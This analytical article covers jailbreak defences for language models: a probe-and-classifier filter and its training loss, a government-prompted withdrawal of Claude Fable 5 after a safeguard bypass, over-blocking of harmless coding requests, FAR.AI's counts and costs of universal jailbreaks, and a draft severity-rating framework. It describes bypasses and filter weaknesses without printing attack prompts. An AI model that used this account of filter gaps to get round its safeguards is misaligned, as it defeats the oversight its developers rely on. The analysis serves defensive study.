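| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the evidence for better security rests on very few vulnerabilities. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and a system with that rate would have one or none about one time in nine. The exchange classifier's result, or a better one, would occur by chance about one time in five. The questions, the rewards and the guarded models also changed between some rounds. The newer systems are probably better, but these counts can't show by how much.

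Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent. In their measurements, however, the older pair already refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, and the version without a probe refused less than the final one. Most of the fall since 2025 must therefore have come from something other than the probe. The final rate is low, at 500 refusals per million requests, a tenth of the number in the earlier example of a guard with 100 jailbreaks to find.

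Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Nobody found such a jailbreak for the two-classifier version during the reward programme either, but expert testers outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. Such jailbreaks may therefore also exist for the final system, even though nobody found one in the programme.

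### How the probe learns from whole conversations

The probe has to judge an unfinished answer, but its training labels apply to complete exchanges. Two conversations may share the same innocent opening, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. An ordinary loss would push the probe to rate that opening as 50 per cent likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, to give z̄ₜ, and then weighting each position in the loss by

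wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 4, the third gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Even if the conversation is labelled harmful, the probe can then rate its opening as safe with almost no penalty. But a confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a large penalty, which suits a filter that ends the answer at the first alarm.

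The probe alone let through roughly 1.4 per cent of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, nearly as few as a fine-tuned classifier, but it flagged more scientific requests that were harmless. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to that classifier, and the system decides using a weighted sum of their scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

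A probe seems less likely than a second classifier to repeat the first classifier's mistakes, because the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. However, the filter can't be used with every model, because the probe needs access to the target's internal activations. A developer who replaces the target presumably has to train a new probe.

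### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was open only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable had stronger safeguards, which were meant to make it fit for general use. On 12 June the US government placed both models under export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, it switched both off for everyone.

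According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that when it repeated the tasks, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On the day of the order, the company had already objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but it named the models it used, so outsiders can check part of its claim.

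Anthropic nevertheless repaired the filter over the following two weeks by training an improved classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal.

Anthropic retrained a classifier in response to the bypass, but it describes the target of the training as a behaviour and doesn't disclose the examples. The developers may have generated variants of the reported prompts, as in Rapid Response, or they may have redrawn the line between allowed and forbidden content. The side effects suggest the second, because the new classifier flags more requests during routine coding and debugging, which a classifier that had only memorised the wording of one attack would be unlikely to do.

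According to Anthropic, the repaired system blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. The company doesn't give the number of trials or a separate result for altered versions of the technique. The figure therefore shows that the repair works against the reported technique, which is the easiest test of a repair. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

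### What harmless users lost

Even before the repair, Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block requests that it knew were probably harmless. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, works like a low blocking threshold, so a request passes only if it looks very clearly safe. The margin also limits weak jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the harmless requests next to it. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass fell within this margin.

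Anthropic's post on the safeguards divides security work into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include penetration testing and writing exploits, which professionals do every day with permission. Anthropic blocks these for now because it can't verify who is asking. It allows many low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. The last group is benign work, which the filters are not supposed to block.

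Debugging and secure coding are on the benign list, so the repair made the system less useful for work that Anthropic itself considers harmless. The company acknowledged this but didn't quantify it. The only published fallback rate predates the repair. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered a fallback. This isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent reported by Cunningham and colleagues, who counted requests rather than sessions and filtered only for weapons.

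When a filter blocks a request, the system reports the block and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model than Fable. The user still gets an answer, so the only loss is in quality. That loss may be small for a routine bug, but the difference in quality could be the whole reason for using Fable on a hard one.

Developers can also repair a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described Fable's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave "What is protein?" as an example of a question to try. Anthropic later updated the biology classifier so that it triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

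### Experts on perfect protection

Security researchers don't expect any repair to be the last. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of testing with most of the leading developers, in which his team got past the safeguards of every model it attacked. The attacks had become much harder to find because developers had worked steadily on their defences. The talk dates from the time of GPT-5, so its findings may not apply to today's systems, but newer evidence is similar. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the testing company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

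In its June posts, Anthropic called full robustness "probably impossible" and expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable. Even a perfect text classifier couldn't tell an attacker from a defender who sends the same request.

The realistic aim is to make jailbreaks narrow or laborious and then catch the ones that succeed. Anthropic monitors for them and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate them, a policy it admits has lost it goodwill. Such a filter needs routine repair, and the protection it gives between repairs depends on how much effort the next jailbreak takes.

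### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI tried to measure that effort in July 2026. Besides the 1,000 random combinations of known techniques that Timm and colleagues describe, it tested each model with 500 attacks that experts had helped to assemble. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the totals, using Timm and colleagues' 75 per cent cut-off for a universal jailbreak.

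| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6 per cent of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77 per cent of the guided ones. On Gemini, the shares were 2 and 46 per cent. Trying known tricks at random is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

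When none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, the true share of successful combinations could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. If every combination was equally likely to be drawn, there could be up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accordingly calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and adds that FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. FAR.AI used known techniques, whereas Davies's team develops new ones against each model.

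FAR.AI also tested whole systems. A request to Fable has to get past both the filters and the model's own training, and the test can't separate their effects, so it gives no success rate for any guard classifier. In the test, two companies' safeguards stopped 1,500 attacks of a kind that often broke the safeguards of the other two companies. FAR.AI argues that the weaker two could catch up with defences already in public use.

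### Which jailbreaks to repair first

Developers have to choose which jailbreaks to fix, because there are hundreds that work and each fix makes the system worse for harmless users. So far they have mostly made that choice alone. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes from his experience as head of FAR.AI that companies listen to reports, but dispute the severity, set their own timetable and don't promise to act.

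In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that get models to help with cyberattacks. Kumari writes that one of its aims is to help developers identify the weaknesses that need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

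- Capability gain measures what the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has.
- Capability scope measures how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of deployment measures how little skill and supervision it takes to use.
- Ease of discovery measures how easily an attacker can find it.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change it. In an invented example, one jailbreak is public, simple and broad. It gets 3 on each of the last three scores but 0 for capability gain, because it yields nothing that other tools don't. A second jailbreak is obscure and awkward to use, with scores of 1, 1 and 0, but its capability gain is 3 because it gives an attacker the model's full unguarded ability. Under the draft, the second should rank higher, even though its scores add up to 5 and the first's add up to 9. The company's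 usual policies would deal with the first.

By this standard, the Fable repair might have been a low priority. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic maintains, the capability gain was zero. The company prioritized the repair because the government had taken the model off the market. None of the four scores measures how a repair would affect harmless users, so a developer would have to weigh that effect separately. When a jailbreak provides no capability gain, a classifier that flags more routine debugging may well be a worse problem than the jailbreak.

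The capability score is also the easiest to dispute, because its baseline changes over time. Anthropic, whose July draft closely resembles the Forum's, gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been rated severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The baseline also depends on competitors' models. If attackers can easily get the same help from a poorly guarded model, a jailbreak of a well-guarded one adds little to what they already have, so the jailbreak's score falls even though nobody has fixed it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.
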